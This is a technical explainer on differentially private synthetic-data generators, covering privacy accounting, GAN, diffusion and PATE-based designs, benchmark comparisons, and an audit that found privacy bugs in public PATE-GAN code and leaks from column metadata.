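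Adding up the ε of every training step greatly overstates the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues introduced a method that gives a tighter bound by tracking the distribution of the loss. For a run with sampling rate q = 0.01, noise level σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34 at δ = 0.00001, while their method gave 1.26. Part of the reduction comes from sampling, because a record that isn't in a batch can't affect that step. In their result, ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

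Unlike a classifier update, each discriminator update in a GAN also uses synthetic records from a generator shaped by earlier discriminator updates. The privacy accounting still holds, because it allows each step to depend in any way on the differentially private outputs of previous steps.

Abadi and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows the training method, has the network's parameters, and may control all the other training records. An attacker who has only a table of synthetic rows is much weaker, and the same privacy guarantee holds against both.

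### What ε means for an attacker

The limit on membership inference introduced earlier, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, is strict at ε = 1 but loosens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so at an FPR of 0.1% the formula allows a TPR of 2,200%, which is no limit at all. The formula stops being informative at this FPR once ε passes about 6.9. (Applying the definition with the two datasets swapped gives a ceiling of 99.995% at ε = 10, which makes no practical difference.)

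A single pair of ε and δ is an incomplete description of a private procedure, however. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, use a fuller one, a curve that gives the most powerful attack's miss rate at every false positive rate. When a procedure adds Gaussian noise to a result that one record can change by at most 1, the curve is

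miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ)

where μ is 1 divided by the noise's standard deviation, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table compares the two limits at an FPR of 0.1%, with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Highest TPR, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR, from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 5 | 15% | 2.4% |
| 10 | No useful limit | 14% |

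A generator with ε = 10 may be better protected than ε alone suggests. DP-SGD with sampled batches doesn't follow the Gaussian curve exactly, but current accounting software can calculate the curve for DP-SGD, and an owner who publishes it gives readers much more information than ε alone. Still, a 14% ceiling would allow an attack to find 140 times as many members as guessing.

The curve also makes it easy to combine the privacy losses of the steps in a pipeline. If preparing the data has μ = 0.5 and training has μ = 1, the whole pipeline has μ = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. The highest possible TPR at a 0.1% FPR rises from 1.8% for training alone to 2.4%. For a table generator like CTGAN, the privacy loss from private column statistics would be included in the same way.

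All these limits apply to one *privacy unit*, the data whose presence the noise hides. The unit is usually one record, but a person may have several. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of someone with two accounts in a system that protects single accounts, whose effective ε rises from 1 to 2. By the same rule, a patient with five scans in the dataset has an ε of 5 instead of 1, and a larger δ. This is a serious weakness for faces and medical images, where a generator can learn what a person looks like from many pictures without copying any of them. Defining the unit as all of a person's records fixes this but requires more noise.

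### DPGAN: noise in the critic's updates

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, applied this approach to a Wasserstein GAN. Their design, DPGAN, works as follows:

1. For each pair of a real and a synthetic record, the program computes the gradient of the difference between the critic's two scores.
2. It adds up the gradients, adds noise, and updates the critic with the average.
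3. It forces each of the critic's weights back into a fixed range.
4. After several critic updates, it updates the generator in the ordinary way, without noise.

Step 3 replaces gradient clipping, since limiting the weights also limits how large any record's gradient can be. Bie and colleagues use a version that clips each gradient instead, as standard DP-SGD does.

The critic is differentially private after every update, so the generator is too, and the owner can release both. Releasing both would be reckless without the noise. Xie and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that an observer who has the generator has no way to invade the privacy of the training data. The guarantee limits what that observer can learn, and with a large ε the limit can be very loose.

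Because of post-processing, generator updates also don't increase ε. Only the noisy discriminator updates do, so a developer can run any number of generator updates between them. In one setting that Bie and colleagues used for 60,000 small images, ε = 10 allowed 450,000 discriminator updates, enough to use each image about 960 times.

The drawback is that noise has to be added for every parameter of the discriminator, and their discriminator had 1.72 million. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in one update has a length of about 1,300, while the clipped gradients of 128 real and 128 synthetic images can't add up to more than 256. The noise points in a new direction each time, so it partly cancels out over many updates, but the discriminator still learns much less well than an ordinary one.

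### PATE-GAN: a student that learns from noisy votes

The second design adapts Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had introduced for classifiers in 2017. *PATE-GAN* (2019) replaces the discriminator with a group of *teachers* and one *student*:

1. The program splits the private records into separate parts and trains one teacher discriminator on each, without noise.
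2. The generator produces synthetic records, and every teacher votes on whether each one is real.
3. The program adds noise to the vote counts and labels the record with the winning answer.
4. The student discriminator trains on the synthetic records and these noisy labels.
5. The generator trains against the student.

The student is necessary because a vote has no gradient for the generator to follow. The privacy comes from putting each patient's record in only one part of the data, so that adding or removing it can change at most one vote per question. If 90 of 100 teachers call a record synthetic, the count without that patient might be 89 or 91, and noise of a few votes hides the difference while almost never changing the winner.

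The owner may release the student and the generator, which are private, but must keep the teachers secret because they are not. Neither the student nor the generator receives a real record, and two networks separate the generator from the data. The protection comes from the noise rather than this separation, since without noise the student would pass on whatever the teachers' votes revealed.

Indirect access also has a drawback. Long, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE*, point out that a student trained only on synthetic records may never learn about kinds of real record that the generator doesn't produce. Another difficulty is that ε itself depends on the private data, because PATE's accounting gives a lower ε when the teachers agree. Publishing ε therefore reveals a little about those data.

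### GS-WGAN: noise where the gradient crosses

Nobody needs to release the discriminator, so there is no need to make it private. GS-WGAN, the design by Chen and colleagues that splits the generator's update into two factors, puts the noise only on the factor that comes from the discriminator:

1. The program splits the private records into many parts and trains a discriminator on each, without noise.
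2. For each generator update, it picks one of these discriminators at random.
3. It computes the gradient of the discriminator's score at each synthetic record, clips it to length 1 and adds noise.
4. The generator uses the noisy gradient and its own calculations to update its parameters.

Clipping removes little of the signal here because an ideal Wasserstein critic's gradient already has length 1, and training pushes real critics towards that length. With an ordinary GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of about 12, with a standard deviation of 10, so clipping to a typical length of 4 would discard most of the signal. Noise is also added to far fewer numbers, since a 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 values, compared with the 1.72 million parameters in Bie and colleagues' discriminator.

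However, the noise in GS-WGAN has to mask a larger possible change than in DP-SGD, where one record contributes at most C to a sum over the whole batch. GS-WGAN's discriminators are unprotected, so in the worst case one patient's record could change a discriminator enough to reverse its gradient. Reversing a gradient of length 1 changes it by 2, and this could happen for every synthetic record in the batch, so the privacy loss from each update grows with the batch size. The random choice in step 2 keeps this loss manageable, because with 1,000 discriminators a given patient's record can affect only about one generator update in a thousand.

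The privacy guarantee covers only the generator, so the developer may release only the generator. The discriminators train on real records without this protection, and anyone who obtained them could probably use them to identify members of the training set, as in the attack by Hayes and colleagues. GS-WGAN pretrains the discriminators on the private data alongside a non-private generator, which the developer must also discard.

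The same layout suits hospitals that can't pool their records. Each hospital keeps its own discriminator and shares only noisy gradients, so the guarantee holds even if the central server is untrustworthy. But when Chen and colleagues tested this layout on handwritten characters held by separate users, ε was 599. That was about ten thousand times lower than for the earlier method they compared it with, yet a guarantee with an ε that large limits an attacker no more than having no guarantee would.

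### G-PATE: teachers that vote on the gradient

Long and colleagues had published a similar idea the year before. Their design, G-PATE, keeps PATE-GAN's teachers but drops the student. The teachers vote directly on how each synthetic record should change:

1. Each teacher, trained on its own part of the data, computes the gradient at a synthetic record.
2. The program compresses the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which doesn't depend on the data and so costs no privacy.
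3. For each remaining coordinate, it divides the range of possible values into equal bins, and every teacher votes for the bin that contains its value.
4. It adds noise to the counts and takes the midpoint of the winning bin, provided that enough teachers agree.
5. It expands the result back to full size and adds it to the synthetic record. The generator then trains to produce something closer to this improved version.

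For example, if most teachers vote to raise a synthetic patient's blood pressure by between 2 and 4 units, the generator receives a 3. A teacher whose part of the data contains one very unusual patient might vote for a much larger change, but the other votes outweigh it. Supporters of ordinary GANs hope for this protection when they say that the discriminator averages over many records. Here, limiting each record's influence and adding noise make it provable.

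The generator is private and may be released, but the teachers must stay secret. The compression in step 2 matters because each coordinate needs its own vote and each vote uses some of the privacy budget. Chen and colleagues criticise the design for this use of the budget and for needing someone to choose the bins by hand.

| Design | Where the noise enters | Private, so may be released | Must stay secret |
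|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | The critic's parameter updates | Critic and generator | Gradients before noise |
| PATE-GAN | Teachers' votes on whether a record is real | Student discriminator and generator | Teachers |
| GS-WGAN | The gradient at each synthetic record | Generator | Discriminators |
| G-PATE | Teachers' votes on that gradient | Generator | Teachers |

DPGAN's guarantee covers the finished critic, so someone who steals it learns no more than the guarantee allows. The guarantees of the last two designs depend on the owner keeping the discriminators private.

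### Diffusion models and VAEs

A diffusion model's loss contains the real record, and the network that computes this loss also generates the synthetic records, so the noise has to go into the released network's updates. The same applies to a VAE's decoder. The VAE's encoder also needs protection, even if the owner deletes it, because one record could change the encoder and so alter the codes that the decoder receives for everyone else's records.

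Because of post-processing, the owner of a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD to ε = 1 can release the model and unlimited samples under the same guarantee as a GAN with ε = 1. The GAN's structure provides no stronger protection at the same ε, but it gives the designer more places to add noise and allows a large generator to train without noise in its own updates.

Training a diffusion model can average a record's gradient over many noisy copies of the same image before adding privacy noise, which gives a steadier signal. Ponomareva and colleagues also describe a method called dp-promise, which uses the noise that diffusion training already adds to images. It applies DP-SGD only to the clearer versions, because the noise in the noisiest ones provides part of the guarantee. A neater proof for one kind of model does not show that it performs better under a given privacy budget.

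### Generators that never train on private data

The separation that private GANs rely on doesn't require a discriminator. DP-MERF, for example, summarises the private data as one long list of averages, adds noise to that list once, and trains a generator to match the noisy list. Once the noise is added, the program no longer needs the private records, so the generator can train for as long as the developer likes without further privacy loss.

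In *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks with Model Inversion*, Chen, Cheung and colleagues (2022) trained the main generator only on public images. For each private image, they searched for the input that made this generator's output most similar to the image. They then trained a small differentially private GAN to produce similar inputs, which they fed to the public generator.

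Their demonstration with handwritten digits also shows that a generator can reproduce private images without having learned anything from them, directly or indirectly. The public generator had trained only on odd digits, yet it produced good copies of private images of even digits when given the right inputs. The information about those images was in the inputs. Publishing the inputs would have been much like publishing the images, so the small GAN that imitated the inputs had to be differentially private.

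*Private Evolution*, which Zinan Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains nothing at all. It needs an existing image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, that can produce random images and make variations of a given one. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The generator produces a starting set of random synthetic images.
2. An image-recognition network turns the private and synthetic images into lists of features, so that the program can compare them.
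3. Each private image casts one vote for the synthetic image most similar to it.
4. The program adds noise to the vote counts.
5. It picks images at random, with a higher chance for those with more votes, and asks the generator for variations on them.
6. The process repeats from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

One private image can change one count by 1 in each round, so modest noise is enough to hide its effect. The total ε depends on the noise and the number of rounds. If one person has many images, scaling down the votes from those images extends the protection to the whole person. The private images never go into the generator, so its provider doesn't have to be trustworthy.

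SecretFan also searches for good synthetic records without passing a gradient to the generator, but it adds no noise to the classifier's labels. It therefore has no differential privacy guarantee, even though its generator's access to the real records is just as indirect.

The claim that the generator never sees the private data is more accurate for Private Evolution than for any GAN, because the private data never change the generator's parameters. The privacy proof still depends on the noise in step 4, and it covers only the private images used in the voting. It does not protect people whose photographs were in the data that originally trained the generator.

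## How well differentially private GANs work and where they have failed

The noise added to make a GAN private also weakens the discriminator, which the generator learns from. Early private GANs produced such poor output that researchers moved on to more elaborate designs, though much of the problem turned out to come from the training schedule.

### Noise and the weakened discriminator

DPGAN adds noise to every discriminator update but not to the generator's updates. Bie and colleagues measured the effect on handwritten digits. Without noise, the discriminator classified about 60% of real and synthetic digits correctly, and the generator learned well from it. With enough noise for ε = 10 and one discriminator update per generator update, the discriminator's accuracy dropped to 50% as soon as training began and never recovered. That is no better than chance, so its gradients gave the generator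 little useful direction.

Their fix was to train the discriminator for longer between generator updates. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the total number of noisy discriminator updates stays at 450,000. With 50 of them for each generator update, the generator takes only 9,000 steps, but in better directions. They measured usefulness by training a classifier on the synthetic digits and testing it on real ones.

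| Training recipe for digits | FID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 10, one discriminator update per generator update | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| ε = 10, 50 discriminator updates | 18.5 | 93.0% |
| ε = 10, larger batches | 13.2 | 94.0% |
| ε = 10, larger batches and an adaptive schedule | 12.8 | 95.1% |
| No noise | 3.4 | 97.0% |

The number of discriminator updates per generator update can be too low or too high. With 10, the images were best after 50,000 discriminator updates, when ε was only about 2.85. After that the generator began to collapse, and many of its 6s and 7s became slight variations on one image. With 200, the generator took too few steps to finish learning before the privacy budget ran out. The adaptive schedule avoids having to search for the right number by starting at one and increasing it whenever the discriminator's accuracy gets too low. It measures that accuracy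 on synthetic images alone, which uses none of the privacy budget because it is post-processing, whereas a check on real images would use some.

Adding less noise would also help the discriminator, but it uses up the privacy budget much faster. At one of the lowest noise levels that Bie and colleagues tried, a budget of ε = 10 allowed only 360 discriminator updates. The best result they got by changing the noise alone was an FID of 127.1 and an accuracy of 57.5%.

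Extra discriminator updates make an ordinary GAN worse. Using ten instead of one raised the FID from 3.4 to 8.3. A developer who added noise to a good non-private recipe would therefore have ended up with a bad private GAN, which probably happened in much of the earlier work. With extra discriminator updates, DPGAN outperformed GS-WGAN, PATE-GAN and G-PATE on digits and on small pictures of clothing, at both ε = 10 and ε = 1. Bie and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so those methods may also improve with better tuning.

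Private GANs still perform much worse with stronger privacy or harder images. At ε = 1, accuracy on digits fell to 81.3%. On small face photographs at ε = 10, the private GAN's FID was 170.8, compared with 30.0 without noise.

### Private GANs and private diffusion models

Private diffusion models appeared at about the same time and did better. On digits at ε = 10, one called DPDM had an FID of 5.0 and an accuracy of 97.3%. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison since then, covers twelve methods on seven image collections, with generating networks of nearly equal size. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic images at ε = 10.

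| Method | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-WGAN | 56.7% | 21.3% | 29.7% | 61.5% |
| DPGAN | 70.3% | 30.5% | 38.2% | 89.2% |
| DPDM (diffusion) | 85.6% | 36.8% | 72.8% | 91.8% |
| PrivImage (diffusion, with public images) | 87.1% | 78.4% | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| Private Evolution | 57.8% | 75.3% | 36.8% | 74.2% |
| Real images, no privacy | 94.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

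DPDM is the fairest comparison for DPGAN, since neither uses public images. At ε = 10, DPDM was ahead on all four collections in the table, but at ε = 1, DPGAN was ahead on three of the seven collections (digits, faces and tissue scans). The benchmark's DPGAN reached 92.7% on digits at ε = 10, a little below what Bie and colleagues had achieved, so careful tuning might close some of the gap with DPDM.

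On CIFAR-10, public images made far more difference than the choice between a GAN and a diffusion model. PrivImage extends DPDM by first training on public photographs selected to resemble the private ones, and it adds noise to the description of the private images that guides the selection. This pretraining raised accuracy from 36.8% to 78.4%, but it didn't help on satellite images, which look little like ordinary photographs. Gong and colleagues also found that such pretraining benefits diffusion models more than GANs.

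When the privacy budget is very small, simpler methods do best. At ε = 0.2 on the clothing images, the most accurate methods, at about 71%, were DP-MERF, which trains a generator to match a noisy list of averages, and the related DP-Kernel. Neither has a discriminator that the noise could weaken, and they add noise to quantities much smaller than a network's gradient.

These results are all for images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. When Gong and colleagues increased the face images to 128 × 128, a classifier trained on DPGAN's images to tell men from women was right 39.9% of the time, worse than random guessing. With DPDM's images, accuracy fell to 71.1%. Gong and colleagues kept the networks small, and larger ones might have done better, although larger private GANs did not reliably give better results on CIFAR-10.

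Many published accuracy figures are also too high. Several earlier studies, including those that introduced GS-WGAN and Private Evolution, picked the best classifier by its score on the private test images. This inflates the reported accuracy and breaks the privacy guarantee, because the choice depends on private data without added noise. Gong and colleagues made the choice with noisy scores, which lowered average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points at ε = 1. They left out dp-promise, the diffusion method that counts the noise already present in training towards its guarantee, because they argue it does not strictly satisfy differential privacy.

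Diffusion models have improved further since the benchmark. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) compares its private diffusion model at ε = 10 with the same model trained without noise on four image collections. Adding noise lowered classifier accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.9 points, but the FID was two to three times as high. *DP-SAPF* (2026) starts from public versions of Stable Diffusion, one of them specialised for medical images, and fine-tunes them privately on faces and tissue scans at their original resolution. For images, there is now little reason to choose a private GAN on quality alone.

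### Noise on the discriminator or on the generator

Researchers working with tables have asked which of a GAN's two networks to protect. Kunar, Birke and colleagues (2021) built two versions of the same tabular GAN in *DTGAN*. One adds noise to the discriminator's parameter updates, as DPGAN does. The other follows GS-WGAN, splitting the table among many discriminators and adding noise to the gradients that the generator receives.

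They trained both on tables of census incomes, credit-card transactions and bank loans. They then trained four kinds of classifier on the real tables and on the synthetic ones, and measured how much worse the classifiers trained on synthetic tables performed. All the figures below are shortfalls or errors, so lower is better.

| Measure | Noise on the discriminator, ε = 1 | Noise on the generator, ε = 1 | No noise |
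|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 16.1 points | 32.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Loss of AUC | 0.302 | 0.377 | 0.042 |
| Error in correlations between columns | 4.17 | 3.07 | 1.61 |

Adding noise to the discriminator gave better results on every measure of classifier performance, while adding it to the generator gave better results on correlations. Kunar and colleagues attribute the generator version's poor classifier performance to splitting the data among discriminators, which leaves each one with few rows and few updates. The generator in that version also has two extra loss terms that use real data. One compares statistics of real and synthetic rows, and the other uses a classifier trained on real rows. Each generator update therefore uses three noisy gradients, which use up three times as much of the privacy budget as one would.

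Both versions performed much worse than the GAN without noise. Even at ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, the discriminator version lost 13 points of accuracy.

The discriminator version's guarantee also has a gap. DTGAN is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, a term that keeps the discriminator's slope near 1 at points between real and synthetic records. Those points depend on the real records, but Kunar and colleagues added noise only to the gradients from the real records, not to the penalty's gradient. Triastcyn and Faltings had already warned in *Generating Higher-Fidelity Synthetic Datasets with Privacy Guarantees* (2020) that this penalty could leak additional information. If the code works as the paper describes, the stated ε of 1 doesn't cover everything that reaches the discriminator.

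The paper's own attack could not have exposed the problem. Even against the GAN without noise, it was right only about 52% to 53% of the time, so its failure to beat guessing against the private versions is not evidence that the noise protected them.

### Whether private GANs leak less at the same ε

Poorer output could be acceptable if private GANs leaked less than private diffusion models with the same guarantee. Ilana Sebag and colleagues argue that they do in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*. They used one half of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for the models under attack and the other half to train the attacker's 20 shadow models. They tested DPGAN with a fixed schedule, DPGAN with the adaptive schedule from Bie and colleagues, and a small version of DPDM.

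| ε | Attack AUC: GAN, fixed | Attack AUC: GAN, adaptive | Attack AUC: diffusion | FID: GAN, fixed | FID: GAN, adaptive | FID: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.74 | – | 0.75 | 5.1 | – | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 39.7 | 18.6 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 101.8 | 34.1 | 30.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 183.2 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The gap in attack AUC at ε = 10 and ε = 5 is large enough to be interesting, and image quality doesn't fully explain it. At ε = 5, the adaptive GAN's images were nearly as good as the diffusion model's, but the attack had an AUC of 0.49 on the GAN and 0.55 on the diffusion model. At ε = 1, the AUCs were 0.48 on the adaptive GAN and 0.52 on the diffusion model, both equally close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so that difference could easily be chance.

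Their explanation uses stability bounds. Let β be the most that removing a record can change the network's loss on any record, on average over the random choices in training. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Sebag and colleagues derive two limits:

advantage ≤ 2 · Q · L_s · β

β ≤ 2 · L · C · α · T / m

Q is the greatest concentration of attack scores around any one value. L_s measures how much the attack score changes when the loss changes, and L measures how much the loss changes when the network's parameters change. C is the clipping length, α the learning rate, T the number of updates and m the number of training records.

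For a diffusion model, L grows because the training loss gives extra weight to images with little noise. At noise level σ, the weight is (σ² + s²)/(σs)², where s is the spread of the data. With s = 0.5, the weight is 5 at σ = 1 and about 10,000 at σ = 0.01, so a small change in the parameters can change the loss a lot. They also expect diffusion models to train for more updates than discriminators do, and conclude that the limit on leakage is much higher for diffusion models.

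A higher limit does not mean more leakage. Two models can have very different upper bounds and leak the same amount, and nothing in the argument shows that either model comes near its bound. The other problems are more specific:

- The derivation treats two training runs, with and without the removed record, as making identical updates whenever that record is absent from the batch. This is true only until the runs first differ. From then on they have different parameters, so they get different gradients from the same records, and the difference can grow.
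- The noise level doesn't appear in the limit on β, because the proof gives both runs the same random noise. The limit therefore can't explain why leakage falls as ε does. It would also suggest a gap between the two kinds of model without noise, where the measured AUCs were almost equal. (Strictly, the limit needs clipped gradients, which the models without privacy did not have.)
- The diffusion model may not have trained for more updates. Its 300 passes over at most half of MNIST, in batches of 128, come to about 80,000 updates. The GANs followed the recipe of Bie and colleagues, whose main setting had 450,000 discriminator updates.

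The experiment also used different attacks on the diffusion model and the GANs, so some of the gap could come from the choice of attack. Against the diffusion model, the attacker used a strong method that compared how likely each denoising loss was for members and for non-members. Against the GANs, the attacker trained a classifier on the discriminator's raw scores. However, a developer would not normally release the discriminator, so a released GAN might leak even less than these figures suggest.

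A simpler explanation for the GANs' low scores is also possible. Noise can reduce a private discriminator to guessing whether an image is real, and such a network has probably stored little about any particular image. That protection would be real, but it would come from the discriminator learning less.

These results all come from one dataset of simple digits, and the table reports AUC rather than the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. GANs were found earlier to leak less than diffusion models without formal privacy, so a similar gap under noise is plausible. But an owner can't rely on it, because both models have the same guarantee at the same ε. If the privacy loss follows the Gaussian curve, no attack on either model can exceed an AUC of about 0.58 at ε = 1 or about 0.92 at ε = 10. The attacks in the experiment scored far below that limit at ε = 10, but a better attack might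 get closer to it.

### An audit of six PATE-GAN programs

A differential privacy guarantee applies to the algorithm in the proof, and it protects people only if the program implements that algorithm correctly. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested six public implementations of PATE-GAN, in which a student discriminator learns from the noisy votes of teachers. Three came from some of the researchers who proposed PATE-GAN, and the others from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and the OpenDP project.

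Their test, a *privacy audit*, turns a membership inference attack into a measurement of ε:

1. The auditor picks a target record and trains the program 1,000 times on a dataset that includes it and 1,000 times on the same dataset without it.
2. The auditor summarises the synthetic table from each run, for example by the minimum, maximum and average of every column.
3. A classifier learns from some of the runs to tell whether the target was in the data.
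4. The auditor tests the classifier on 400 other runs of each kind and counts its mistakes.

The limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference rearranges to

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5% therefore implies an ε of at least about 2.3. To allow for luck, the auditor replaces the measured error rates with the highest rates consistent with the results at 95% confidence. Even an attack that makes no mistakes in 400 runs of each kind could have true error rates of about 0.9%, so the largest ε the auditor can report from that many runs is log(0.991/0.0092), or about 4.7.

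Ganev and colleagues set six programs to ε = 1 and tested each against an attacker who had only the synthetic data. The first test was an artificial worst case, with four identical records of zeros and a target made of ones. The second used a real table of 858 patients screened for cervical cancer, with an unusual patient as the target. All six programs failed both tests, with measured values of ε well above 1.

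Reading the code, they found 19 privacy violations, some of them basic:

- The first public version, from 2019, and the Turing Institute's version had no teachers. A single discriminator trained on all the records, and the program did not track the privacy loss.
- The authors' 2021 version had an indexing error that gave every teacher the same part of the data. Their version in the synthcity library let every teacher see all the data. Both errors undo the separation that PATE's guarantee depends on.
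- The 2021 version used a setting λ as the size of the noise, while its accounting treated λ as the inverse of that size. At λ = 0.001, the audit's setting, it added noise of size 0.001 to the votes and charged for noise of size 1,000.
- synthcity had another indexing error that made it severely underestimate ε.

The Borealis AI and OpenDP programs failed the audit even though both gave each teacher its own part of the data and overestimated ε, which is an error on the safe side. Ganev and colleagues suspect a flaw in PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis, which differs from the original PATE analysis by a factor of two in one place and omits a condition in another. If they are right, even correct code would not guarantee the stated level of privacy.

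None of the six programs in the audit reproduced PATE-GAN's published accuracy, and their average shortfalls ranged from 25% to 77%. The closest match came from giving the 2019 version the exact proportion of each label in the private data, as its code expected. On a table of credit-card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, this raised the average AUC of the fraud classifiers from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.876, close to the published 0.874. Across four tables, the average shortfall fell from 25% to 3%. The exact proportions are private information and were used without added noise, so at least some of the apparent success of private training could have come from information the privacy guarantee didn't cover.

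The auditors told the developers about the errors in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, and two of the libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### What an audit can and cannot show

A measured ε above the claimed one is strong evidence that the program does not provide the claimed privacy, even if there is a proof that it does. A measured ε below the claimed one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, as with any failed attack. An audit that can measure an ε of at most 4.7 cannot detect a violation in a program with a claimed ε of 10. An audit's result also applies only to the settings and data tested.

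An audit can't locate the error, so Ganev and colleagues had to record which rows each teacher received, plot the programs' running totals of privacy loss and read the code line by line.

Gong and colleagues ran no audits in their image benchmark. They said that suitable auditing methods for image generators were lacking and that a formal guarantee already limits leakage, though they called auditing an important way to catch errors. The PATE-GAN results are a good reason not to rely on the formal guarantee alone. The top methods in the image benchmark may be correctly coded, but we shouldn't assume so without a test.

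### Ranges and categories read from the private table

One of the most common privacy violations in the six PATE-GAN programs involved column *metadata*, such as a column's smallest and largest values or its list of categories, which a table generator needs before training. Four of the programs read the ranges directly from the private data before adding any noise, so the noise did not protect them.

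Suppose the oldest patient in a hospital table is 104 and the next oldest is 97. The program scales ages to lie between 0 and 1, trains privately, and converts the synthetic ages back using the real minimum and maximum. Synthetic ages can then go up to 104, but they would stop at 97 if the oldest patient were not in the data. A single synthetic patient aged 101 therefore proves that the 104-year-old was in the table, whatever the value of ε. A rare diagnosis that appears in the list of categories only because one patient has it would reveal that patient in the same way.

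Other private generators can have the same problem. *Synthetic Data* (2020), by Theresa Stadler and colleagues, shows that metadata taken from the raw table can undermine a private generator's formal guarantee. Taking the metadata from an independent sample of the population protected people much better but made the synthetic data less useful. Stadler's team was also one of the first to find that PATE-GAN's 2019 code leaked more than it should.

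*Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) tests two private generators at ε = 1, with a target record outside the range of all the others. Reading the range directly from the data broke the privacy guarantee, whichever of four private methods was then used to sort the values into bins. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) reports near-perfect attacks in such cases. When the program instead estimated the range with noise and counted this step against the privacy budget, common attacks did no better than guessing, even on worst-case targets. The synthetic data lost 2.5% to 8% of their usefulness on average.

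Both papers recommend the simpler solution of taking the ranges and categories from a public source, such as a census codebook, where one exists. A hospital might allow ages from 0 to 120 and use a standard list of diagnosis codes, regardless of which patients are in the table.
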